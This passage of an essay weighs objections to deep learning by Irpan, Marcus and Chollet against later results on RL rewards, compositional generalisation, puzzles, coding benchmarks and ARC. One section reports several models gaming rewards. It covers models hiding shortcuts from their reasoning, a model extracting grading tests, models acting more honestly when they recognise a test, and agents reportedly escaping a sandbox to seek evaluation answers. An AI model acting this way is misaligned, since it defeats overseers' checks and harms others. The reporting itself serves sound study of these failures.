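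The designers could have rewarded only a finished stack, but Irpan noted that this often makes the reward too sparse. The alternative is to keep adding reward terms and adjusting their weights. He had heard of a simulated hand that was rewarded for how far it drove in a nail. It punched the nail, so the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer. The hand then picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail.

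Partial credit does not have to invite shortcuts. Ng, Harada and Russell had proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that one kind of shaping is safe. The designer gives every state *s* a progress score Φ(*s*), and each move from *s* to *s*′ earns

extra reward = Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

(If later rewards count for less, the first term shrinks by the same discount.) Suppose the score rises by 1 for each metre closer to the finish. A boat that moves 50 metres forward and 50 metres back gains 50 points and loses them again, so going in circles earns nothing. But the theorem guarantees only that shaping leaves the best strategy unchanged. It doesn't correct a badly described goal, and partial progress towards a goal such as "tidy" is no easier to define than the goal itself.

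The same problem had already appeared with language in 2017, when Salesforce used RL to train a summarising model with ROUGE as the reward. ROUGE automatically measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written one. The model got the highest ROUGE score of those tested, but its summaries broke up into fragments such as "In 11 races.", and Salesforce chose a different model.

### Exploration and Montezuma's Revenge

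Irpan considered such exploits the exception, and thought that systems more often settle on a mediocre strategy and never find a better one. A simulated two-legged robot, rewarded for forward speed, learned to flip onto its back and push itself along. He guessed that falling forward had earned more than standing still, that a flip had earned slightly more, and that moving while lying down was then easier than learning to stand up and run. Running would have earned more, so the reward did not cause the failure.

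An RL system has to divide its effort between *exploration* (trying new actions) and *exploitation* (repeating those that have worked). Researchers had proposed many ways to improve exploration, such as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Irpan knew of none that worked consistently, and he doubted that anyone would soon find one that worked everywhere.

The usual test of exploration was the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, on which DeepMind's 2015 system scored zero. To score any points, the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a rolling skull and reach a key, and most mistakes are fatal. If this took 30 correct decisions in a row, and a random player got each one right half the time, the player would succeed about once in a billion attempts.

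Eight months after Irpan's essay, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) described a system that averaged about 8,000 points on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, against roughly 4,700 for the average human. The system uses a network with fixed random weights to turn each screen into a list of numbers, and trains a second network to predict those numbers. The second network predicts well for familiar screens and badly for new ones, so its error can serve as a bonus for novelty.

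Exploration bonuses were not the universal method that Irpan doubted. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Taïga, Fedus and colleagues found that the bonuses helped in *Montezuma's Revenge* but gave no meaningful advantage over simple random exploration across Atari games generally. DeepMind's Agent57 came closer in 2020. It adjusted how much it explored during training and beat the human benchmark on all 57 games, though only after tens of billions of frames of play.

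### Letting people choose

One way to avoid writing a reward function is to learn it from people's judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices. If it gives clips A and B total rewards of *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

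P(A preferred to B) = *e*^*r*(A) ÷ (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B))

If the reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, it predicts a 0.73 probability that the person will choose A. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chooses A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the person chooses B. Gradient descent makes a larger correction in the second case. Once trained, the reward model can score far more behaviour than any person could watch, and RL trains the system on those scores.

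A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Nobody had to write a formula for a backflip. Irpan cited this work and was struck that a reward learned from human ratings could be easier to learn from than the original hand-written one.

OpenAI used the method to train language models to follow instructions. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 models on human-written answers. They then had people rank several answers to the same request, fitted a reward model to the rankings, and used its scores as the reward to train the language models further with RL. People preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-weight model to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights.

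A learned reward is only an estimate of what people want, and a system can exploit its errors. In the 2017 experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the problem using a large reward model in place of human judgement. As language models were trained against smaller reward models, the large model's scores for their output rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Developers can stop training early or penalise the model for moving too far from where it started, but neither makes the reward more accurate.

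### Letting a program mark the answer

The other way is to train on problems whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach famous in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1*. For mathematics, the program compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for code it ran tests. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because it expected large-scale RL to exploit them. One version, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to RL without worked examples. Its success rate on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

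A reward given only for a correct final answer is sparse, and by Irpan's reasoning it should have been too rare to learn from. That would be true for an untrained network, which would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts if it chose each token at random from 100,000 possibilities. A pretrained model, however, already gets some problems right.

Suppose the model solves a certain problem 5 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's method samples a group of answers to each problem, say 16, and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

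advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of answering correctly, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 per cent. If exactly one is right, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, which gives the right answer an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one −0.26. Training makes the steps in the right answer more likely and those in the wrong answers slightly less likely. At a success rate of 20 per cent, 97 per cent of groups of 16 contain a right answer, so useful feedback becomes more frequent as the model improves.

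If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a starting success rate of one in a million, only about one group in 62,500 would contain a correct answer. Pretraining therefore avoids the exploration problem only where it raises the success rate well above that level.

Researchers disagree about how far RL can take a model beyond its starting point. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that when all models had enough attempts at each problem, the original models solved more problems than the versions trained with RL. This suggests that RL had mostly made existing solutions more frequent. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found that longer training on more varied tasks could let a model solve some problems that the original never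 solved. Both results are compatible with the example above, since a model that masters easier problems may begin to solve harder ones occasionally.

### What Irpan expected

Irpan ended his essay with nine ways RL might come to work better, two of which closely match these developments. One was to use RL only for fine-tuning, as DeepMind had done with AlphaGo, its Go program, which first learned from human games. The other was to learn the reward function from data, including human ratings.

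He also suggested that a good starting point could greatly reduce learning time. He thought designing one for the real world would be very hard, though probably not impossible, and was excited by *metalearning*, which trains a system on many tasks so that it picks up new ones quickly. Language models got their starting point mainly from predicting text, which was not on his list. He listed nine possibilities without dates or odds, and some were likely to prove right, so he deserves less credit for the list than he would for a firm prediction. But it shows that someone who knew the faults well could already see plausible ways around them.

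### Models still exploit their rewards

Training can teach a model to mention fewer of the shortcuts it takes, as happened in a small run at Google that did not contribute to any released model. Training in this run also acted on the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before answering. Over the run, language about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, and the share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these results from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

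Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where training did not act on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the training pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. The comparison does not cover the 26 per cent rise, which might have happened without that pressure.

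*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that openly available models consistently learned to exploit their rewards during RL. When training included a penalty for straying from the original model, they still cheated, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

Models also cheat after training is finished. The evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests used to grade its work. METR also estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to complete it half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider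 either figure robust.

Cheating rates now differ widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures them in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. In one example, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test.

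| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The low figures are encouraging, but they may not hold outside the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment, presented as very tentative, in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the instructions began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. A model that recognises a test could therefore look more honest in that test than it is in ordinary use. METR says it could become more worried if visible misbehaviour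 became much rarer, since models might have learned to evade detection.

The consequences of gaming rewards have also grown since the boat race. According to InternetUA, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Work that no program can mark

A program can check a sum or run a piece of software, but it can't determine whether a legal strategy is wise or a research question is worth asking. Developers still need people's judgements for such work, directly or through a reward model, and people often like an answer for the wrong reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main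 reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Another approach is to have a second model mark answers against a checklist. For a summary of a contract, the checklist might include the notice period and the penalty for late payment. Each item is easier to judge than overall quality, but someone has to decide what belongs on the list, much as someone had to choose the terms of the block-stacking reward. A summary could include every item and still mislead the reader about what the contract means.

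Some results also arrive too late to be convenient rewards. A company may learn only after five years whether a business plan was good, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome. Skills learned in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, may carry over to this kind of work, but success in those subjects does not show how much.

### How the objection scores

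Irpan was right that hand-written rewards produced absurd behaviour and that even a sound reward could leave a system stuck. He may have put too little weight on exploits that look deliberate. He called them the exception, but they are now the more prominent problem in language models.

His doubt about a universal exploration method has held up so far. Agent57 worked across a whole set of Atari games, and pretraining made exploration much easier where human text contained something close to a solution, but neither works everywhere. He was also right to expect that RL could improve in other ways.

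He did not claim that these problems would block general AI, and he described deep RL as one of the closest things to it. A reader could still extend his demand for an exact reward into an argument that RL cannot help build broadly capable systems until somebody can specify exactly what people want. Instruction-following models are strong evidence against this argument, because they became useful even though their rewards were rough estimates of what people want.

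Developers have *bypassed* the need to write rewards by hand for most language tasks, by learning the reward from people's choices or checking answers automatically. The exploration problem is *solved* for *Montezuma's Revenge* and *bypassed* where a pretrained model already succeeds sometimes. The objection that rewards are easily gamed is still *standing*. Some finished models rarely cheat in tests, but RL still teaches models to exploit faulty rewards, and developers cannot yet rely on a model's own account of how it got its answer.

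## Networks cannot apply a rule to new combinations

A good reward helps little if a network learns the wrong lesson from it. Marcus thought networks learned the wrong lesson even from correct examples, because they picked up patterns in the examples rather than the rule behind them.

Someone who learns a new verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax". Researchers call this *systematic generalisation*, which means applying a known rule to a new combination of familiar parts. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks could not be relied on for it. They accepted that a network might happen to behave systematically, but thought nothing in its design guaranteed this.

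### Jump, and jump twice

The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni turned the argument into a test called SCAN, which they described in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). The test pairs about 20,000 commands in simplified English with the actions that carry them out. "Run left and walk" becomes TURN_LEFT RUN WALK, and "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. "Look around right" means turning right and then looking, repeated four times, so "look around right thrice and walk twice" takes 26 actions.

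Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, then the standard design for language, which read a sentence one word at a time. They held back different commands for testing:

| Commands held back from training | Best accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

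In the last two tests, the training data contained "turn left" or "jump" only as a complete command. The network had still learned to produce the action TURN_LEFT in many settings, because it also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left". It had produced JUMP only in reply to the single word. A person would treat "jump" like "walk" or "run", but nothing in the training data led the network to do so.

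Some researchers questioned how much the test proved. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up by the same group, called the failure on longer commands unsurprising because these networks struggle with long sequences. It tested new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", and found more generalisation but still no sign that the networks had learned the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reported that convolutional networks, the kind common in image recognition, did better than recurrent ones, but their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

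### Copying even numbers

In a simpler example from 1997, Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks then copied some even numbers that were not in the training data, but failed on every odd number, outputting 14 when given 15, for example.

A network trained to copy even binary numbers fails on odd ones because of how gradient descent changes weights. If a weight *w* multiplies an input *x* and the right answer is *y*, the loss is (*wx* − *y*)² and its slope is 2*x*(*wx* − *y*), which is zero whenever *x* is zero. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so training never changes the weights that multiply the last digit. The network gets that digit right throughout training by always answering 0, so it later copies 1111 (15) as 1110 (14).

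Marcus concluded that networks *interpolate*, filling in answers between their training examples, but cannot *extrapolate* beyond the region those examples cover. This was his main reason for looking beyond deep learning. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, replied that no method extrapolates. He argued that apparent extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes the old and new cases look alike.

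*Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) reproduced the failure and then removed it with several small changes. One was convolution, which uses the same few weights at every position, so whatever the network learns about the other digits also applies to the last. The error on odd numbers fell from 0.99 to less than 0.0001. Marcus had already granted that convolution solves problems of this kind, but said the solution was not general.

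Mitchell and colleagues agreed with Marcus that the underlying problem is pervasive. "Copy every digit" and "copy the first four digits, then write 0" fit the even binary numbers in the training data equally well, so the data do not determine which rule is right. Any learner needs a further assumption, here that all digits work the same way. The disagreement is about where that assumption can come from. Marcus expected it to come from built-in machinery for handling symbols, but a network might also acquire it from earlier training on other material.

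### One step at a time

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) tested a version of GPT-3, a large language model with plenty of earlier training, on SCAN's longer commands without training it on SCAN. Their prompt gave 8 examples of how to break a command into shorter ones and 14 examples of how to translate short commands into actions.

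For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model first lists "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It translates "look right", and the program that calls the model adds the answer to the prompt. Translating "look around right" then takes only one new step, and the model continues through the list in the same way.

The model got 16.7 per cent of the long commands right with ordinary examples, and 16.2 per cent with examples that included written reasoning but didn't break the commands down. With the step-by-step method, it got 99.7 per cent right, failing on 13 commands. Specialised systems had trained on more than 15,000 commands to solve the same test.

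People had worked out how to break the commands down, though, which is easy in SCAN. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) points out that the whole language has only 20 grammar rules, which is why eight examples were enough. The model was also allowed to write "LOOK" * 2 for a repeated action, which a script expanded afterwards. The same approach reached only 74 per cent when joining the last letters of 12 words, a task with no such shorthand.

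SCAN had been online for years by then, so the model's pretraining data might have included it. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for the result, because they should have helped with the ordinary prompt too. The model's earlier exposure to the individual words is a harder objection to dismiss. Its training data certainly included "jump" and "twice" in many sentences, so nobody can rerun the original "jump" test on it, because that test requires a network whose whole training is known.

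### Practice on invented languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained an ordinary transformer using a method called *meta-learning for compositionality* (MLC). The network does a long series of exercises, each in a different invented language. Some nonsense words stand for colours and others for operations, such as repeating or swapping what stands next to them. In each exercise, the network sees a few examples and then answers new questions in that language. Because the words change meaning from one language to the next, the network can't rely on memorised meanings and has to work them out from the examples.

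Networks trained this way scored more than 99 per cent on SCAN's "jump" test but still failed on longer commands. Lake and Baroni presented the method as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

A re-test from November 2026 shows that the success was narrow. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained their own copy of the network, which scored 95.2 per cent on the standard questions. But 178 of the 200 test languages used a combination of rule types that had already occurred in training. Accuracy fell from 98.4 per cent on two-word inputs to 64.5 per cent on eight-word inputs, the longest in training, and to 16.3 per cent on nine-word inputs. A wider network barely improved the overall score.

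Their most telling experiment used two operations, one that reverses the order of its arguments and one that keeps it. The examples demonstrated both operations and both ways of pairing them. Some questions then chained three operations, with the order-keeping one between two reversals. The transformer could answer the two parts of these questions separately in 98.8 per cent of cases, but in one version of the language it got none of the full questions right. It mostly answered as if all three operations were reversals. It answered equally long questions with three reversals perfectly, so length was not the problem.

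This is close to what Marcus described, and the training data did include the parts. But the networks were small and were trained only on these exercises. Willkomm and colleagues suggest that large models may have the same weakness, hidden by the variety of their training data, but their experiments did not test this. No one yet knows how people would do on the chained questions.

Variety in the training data does seem to matter. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) trained models on between 4 and 80 per cent of SCAN's distinct commands while keeping the number of training examples at 100,000. Models that saw fewer distinct commands did worse on new combinations. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) also reports a benefit from variety, although its results differed greatly between random seeds.

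### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a group at Apple raised a similar objection to *reasoning models*, language models that write out their working at length before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested them on four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

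Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point they also wrote less working, though they had room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. On River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying actors and their agents in a small boat, the models mostly failed with three pairs, though the solution takes only 11 moves.

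Critics objected that some of the solutions were too long for the models to write out. If a move takes ten tokens, solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, and the models' limit was 64,000. They also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped those River Crossing puzzles and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

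Neither objection explains why the models failed with eight disks, since that puzzle has a well-known solution and its moves can be written out in under 3,000 tokens. The first mistake typically came at around move 40. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models could solve River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when given solvable puzzles, but still had trouble with Hanoi at about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a similar limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1.

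A sudden collapse need not mean that a model lacks the rule. If it makes each move correctly 99 per cent of the time, it will complete 31 moves in 73 per cent of attempts and 255 moves in only 8 per cent. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple calculation fits real models poorly, because errors at different steps are related. They proposed that small inaccuracies build up in attention, the part of a transformer that picks out the relevant earlier tokens, until they cross a threshold. In one simple case, their formula becomes

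accuracy = 1 − *e*^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task and *r* is a noise rate. With *r* at 0.0001, accuracy is nearly 100 per cent at 30 steps, 63 per cent at 100 and 11 per cent at 300.

Raju and Netrapalli tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. They numbered the disks at random, so that a memorised solution would not work, and supplied the method. Accuracy still fell along the predicted curve as the number of moves grew. This fit makes it less necessary to explain the errors as a failure of reasoning, though it does not prove their cause. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in ordinary addition, which did not fit the formula until the prompt forced the model to use one particular method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would be unexpected in a system with a single rule for addition.

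### Doing the steps or writing the program

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a quick test of whether several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, could write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models did so with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reply that this misses the point. They compare it to a calculus exam, where a student cannot answer by having a computer solve the integral.

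Apple tested whether a network can carry out a rule itself, while the critics tested whether it can write a program that carries out the rule. A correct general program for the Tower of Hanoi expresses a rule that covers any number of disks. But that program is a textbook exercise, so a model may be reproducing it from its training data. A newly invented puzzle would be a better test.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. A language model chose every move, but the surrounding software gave it one move at a time and took a vote among several answers. This suggests that unreliability over long sequences caused the collapse, at least in Hanoi, since the same kind of model can apply the rule a million times when software catches its errors.

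The models in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to where the best models of late 2026 would fail.

### How the objection scores

The observation was accurate. The networks of 2017 did fail on "jump twice", and the even-number failure follows directly from how gradient descent works.

Marcus predicted that progress would take a different kind of solution, and whether he was right depends on what counts as different. GPT-3 was an ordinary network given a carefully written prompt, and MLC used an ordinary transformer with unusual training, so on a strict reading he was wrong about SCAN. But he had wanted deep learning combined with symbolic AI, and a language model that writes and runs a program fits that description fairly well, so he can reasonably claim partial credit.

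The claim that this weakness would block progress toward general AI has held up less well. Models gained a wide range of abilities without any general solution to extrapolation, largely because huge and varied training sets left fewer tasks that required it. A narrower objection still holds, because a model may handle every part of a problem yet fail on an unfamiliar combination, with no obvious sign beforehand.

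The "jump" test is *solved* if the change in training is allowed. The difficulty with longer commands is *bypassed* by breaking them into steps. The objection about long unaided calculation was still *standing* for the reasoning models of 2025, though a system that can run programs *bypasses* it when the model can write the correct program.

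## Deep learning cannot program, reason or plan

A model that writes a program to do its arithmetic is doing something François Chollet had said was beyond deep learning. In a May 2017 essay on the Keras blog, he imagined a data set of hundreds of thousands or even millions of product descriptions written by product managers, each paired with source code that engineers had written to match. He claimed that nobody could use this data to train a deep learning model to read a new description and produce the code. He also said that reasoning, planning and applying the scientific method were beyond deep learning, and that even learning to sort a list was "tremendously difficult" for a network.

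Irpan and Lawrence had described weaknesses that better methods might reduce, but Chollet gave a reason why more layers and more data could not fix deep learning's inability to program, reason or plan.

### Why a smooth mapping needs so many examples

Gradient descent works only if the loss has a slope, so a network's output has to change gradually as its weights and inputs change. Chollet therefore described a trained network as a smooth mapping from one space to another, like a surface that training bends until it passes close to the examples. Like Marcus, he thought a network could only fill in answers near its examples, which he called *local generalisation*, so the examples have to lie close together.

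Programs are full of abrupt rules. Suppose a shop charges £5 for delivery but nothing on orders of £50 or more. A smooth curve fitted to examples at £40 and £60 falls gradually from £5 to zero between them, and might give a charge of £2.50 on an order of £50. More examples near £50 would shrink the error, but a programmer can state the whole rule in one line. The number of examples needed also grows rapidly with the number of inputs. If each input can take ten values, covering every combination takes 100 examples for two inputs and 10 billion for ten.

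This argument is fairly convincing for a network that answers in one pass, but a language model makes many. It picks a token, adds it to its input and runs again, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 1,000 passes. Each token is a discrete choice, and the model can read back exactly what it wrote earlier. In a companion essay, *The future of deep learning*, Chollet granted that recurrent networks were slightly less limited because they repeat a transformation in a loop. He objected that they pass information from step to step only as continuous numbers, but a language model also passes it on as words.

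The distance between examples also depends on how the network represents them, much as Dietterich had told Marcus. Two programs that share no variable names may have similar representations in a network that has learned to represent loops.

### From one function to a whole program

The first serious test came in 2021, with OpenAI's Codex. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) further trained a GPT model with 12 billion weights on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. They then gave it 164 new problems, each with the name of a function and a short description in English, and ran tests on the code it wrote. Codex solved 28.8 per cent at the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex solved 70.2 per cent at least once.

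Codex learned this by predicting the next token, with no reinforcement learning and no tools. But when a description chained simple operations together, each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of two or three, a weakness Chollet would have expected.

SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, was closer to the work of developing a product than tests that ask for a short function. It uses 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects. A system receives the project's files and a user's report of a fault, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The best model at the time fixed about 2 per cent. By late 2025 leading models fixed around 80 per cent of a 500-problem selection that engineers had checked for fairness. However, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half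 of the SWE-bench solutions that had passed the tests, because of poor code quality or because they broke the project's conventions.

Models later wrote whole programs. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could compile the Linux kernel, for roughly $20,000. This is good evidence that models can write large programs, but weaker evidence on Chollet's example, which starts from a product manager's description. A compiler has an unusually exact specification, many existing versions to learn from and plenty of tests, while a product manager's description leaves engineers to work out much of that.

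Everyday use supports the same conclusion. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) takes its figure from the company's securities filing. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work, so the figure is better evidence of who writes the code than of who decides what to build.

### Measuring the length of a task

To compare models on work of very different sizes, METR uses the *time horizon*, the measure it estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. In its simplest form, the fitted curve is

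success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 4 hours and β = 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. The model itself may finish much faster.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. A person would normally need some sort of plan for a task that takes three working days, so this counts against Chollet's claim about planning as well as his claim about programming.

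The direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact number. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. As a result, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Many of the human completion times for the longest tasks were also guesses rather than measurements.

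Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. This complicates any forecast that simply extends the doubling trend.

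More importantly, the horizon leaves out tasks where nobody can check success automatically. Models are weaker at these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Chollet's claim included the scientific method, and choosing a research direction depends on this sort of judgement.

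Work inside companies is also messier than a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from a general capability index with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation rather than from METR's measurements.

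The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by using real freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as game development, architecture and video animation. People judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

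A client's brief is quite similar to Chollet's product description, since both are loose requests that someone has to turn into a finished product. The best agent still falls short on nearly six in ten projects, but the top score has risen sixteenfold in 13 months, so the limit does not look fixed.

### Chollet's own test

Chollet had a principled reason to distrust most of this evidence. He argued that once researchers fix a task, they can always make a system better at it with more data, so a high score need not show any ability to deal with novelty. In 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called *ARC-AGI*, a test that was meant to be impossible to practise for.

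Each task shows three or four pairs of small coloured grids, each with an input and an output. In an invented example, every input has several shapes on a black background, and every output has only the largest shape, moved to the top left corner. The solver then receives a new input and must draw the whole output. Each task follows a different rule. The tasks assume only what Chollet calls core knowledge, the basic understanding people are born with, and not facts or language.

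For five years, results on François Chollet's ARC test supported his view. In the 2025 edition of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he estimates that language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, while the scores of base models, which answer without first writing out their reasoning, rose only from 0 to around 10 per cent. He says most readers would score above 95 per cent.

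In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 per cent on ARC at about $200 a task, and 88 per cent at more than $20,000 a task. Chollet wrote that it was the first AI model to show signs of genuine fluid intelligence, his term for adapting to new problems on the spot. He also thought the cost showed that something was missing, since a program could in principle solve ARC by trying every possible rule.

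In 2024 he and Mike Knoop had founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs yearly competitions and has since released two harder versions:

| Version | What the solver faces | Early AI results | Later AI results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles, most of them almost instant for a person | 0% (GPT-2) | 88% (o3 preview, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Harder grid puzzles, about 5 minutes each for a person | About 0% for base models | 91.25% (competition winner, December 2026) |
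| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games with no instructions or stated goal | 0.26% | 81.2% on the standard set-up, 100% with the maker's own adapter (December 2026) |

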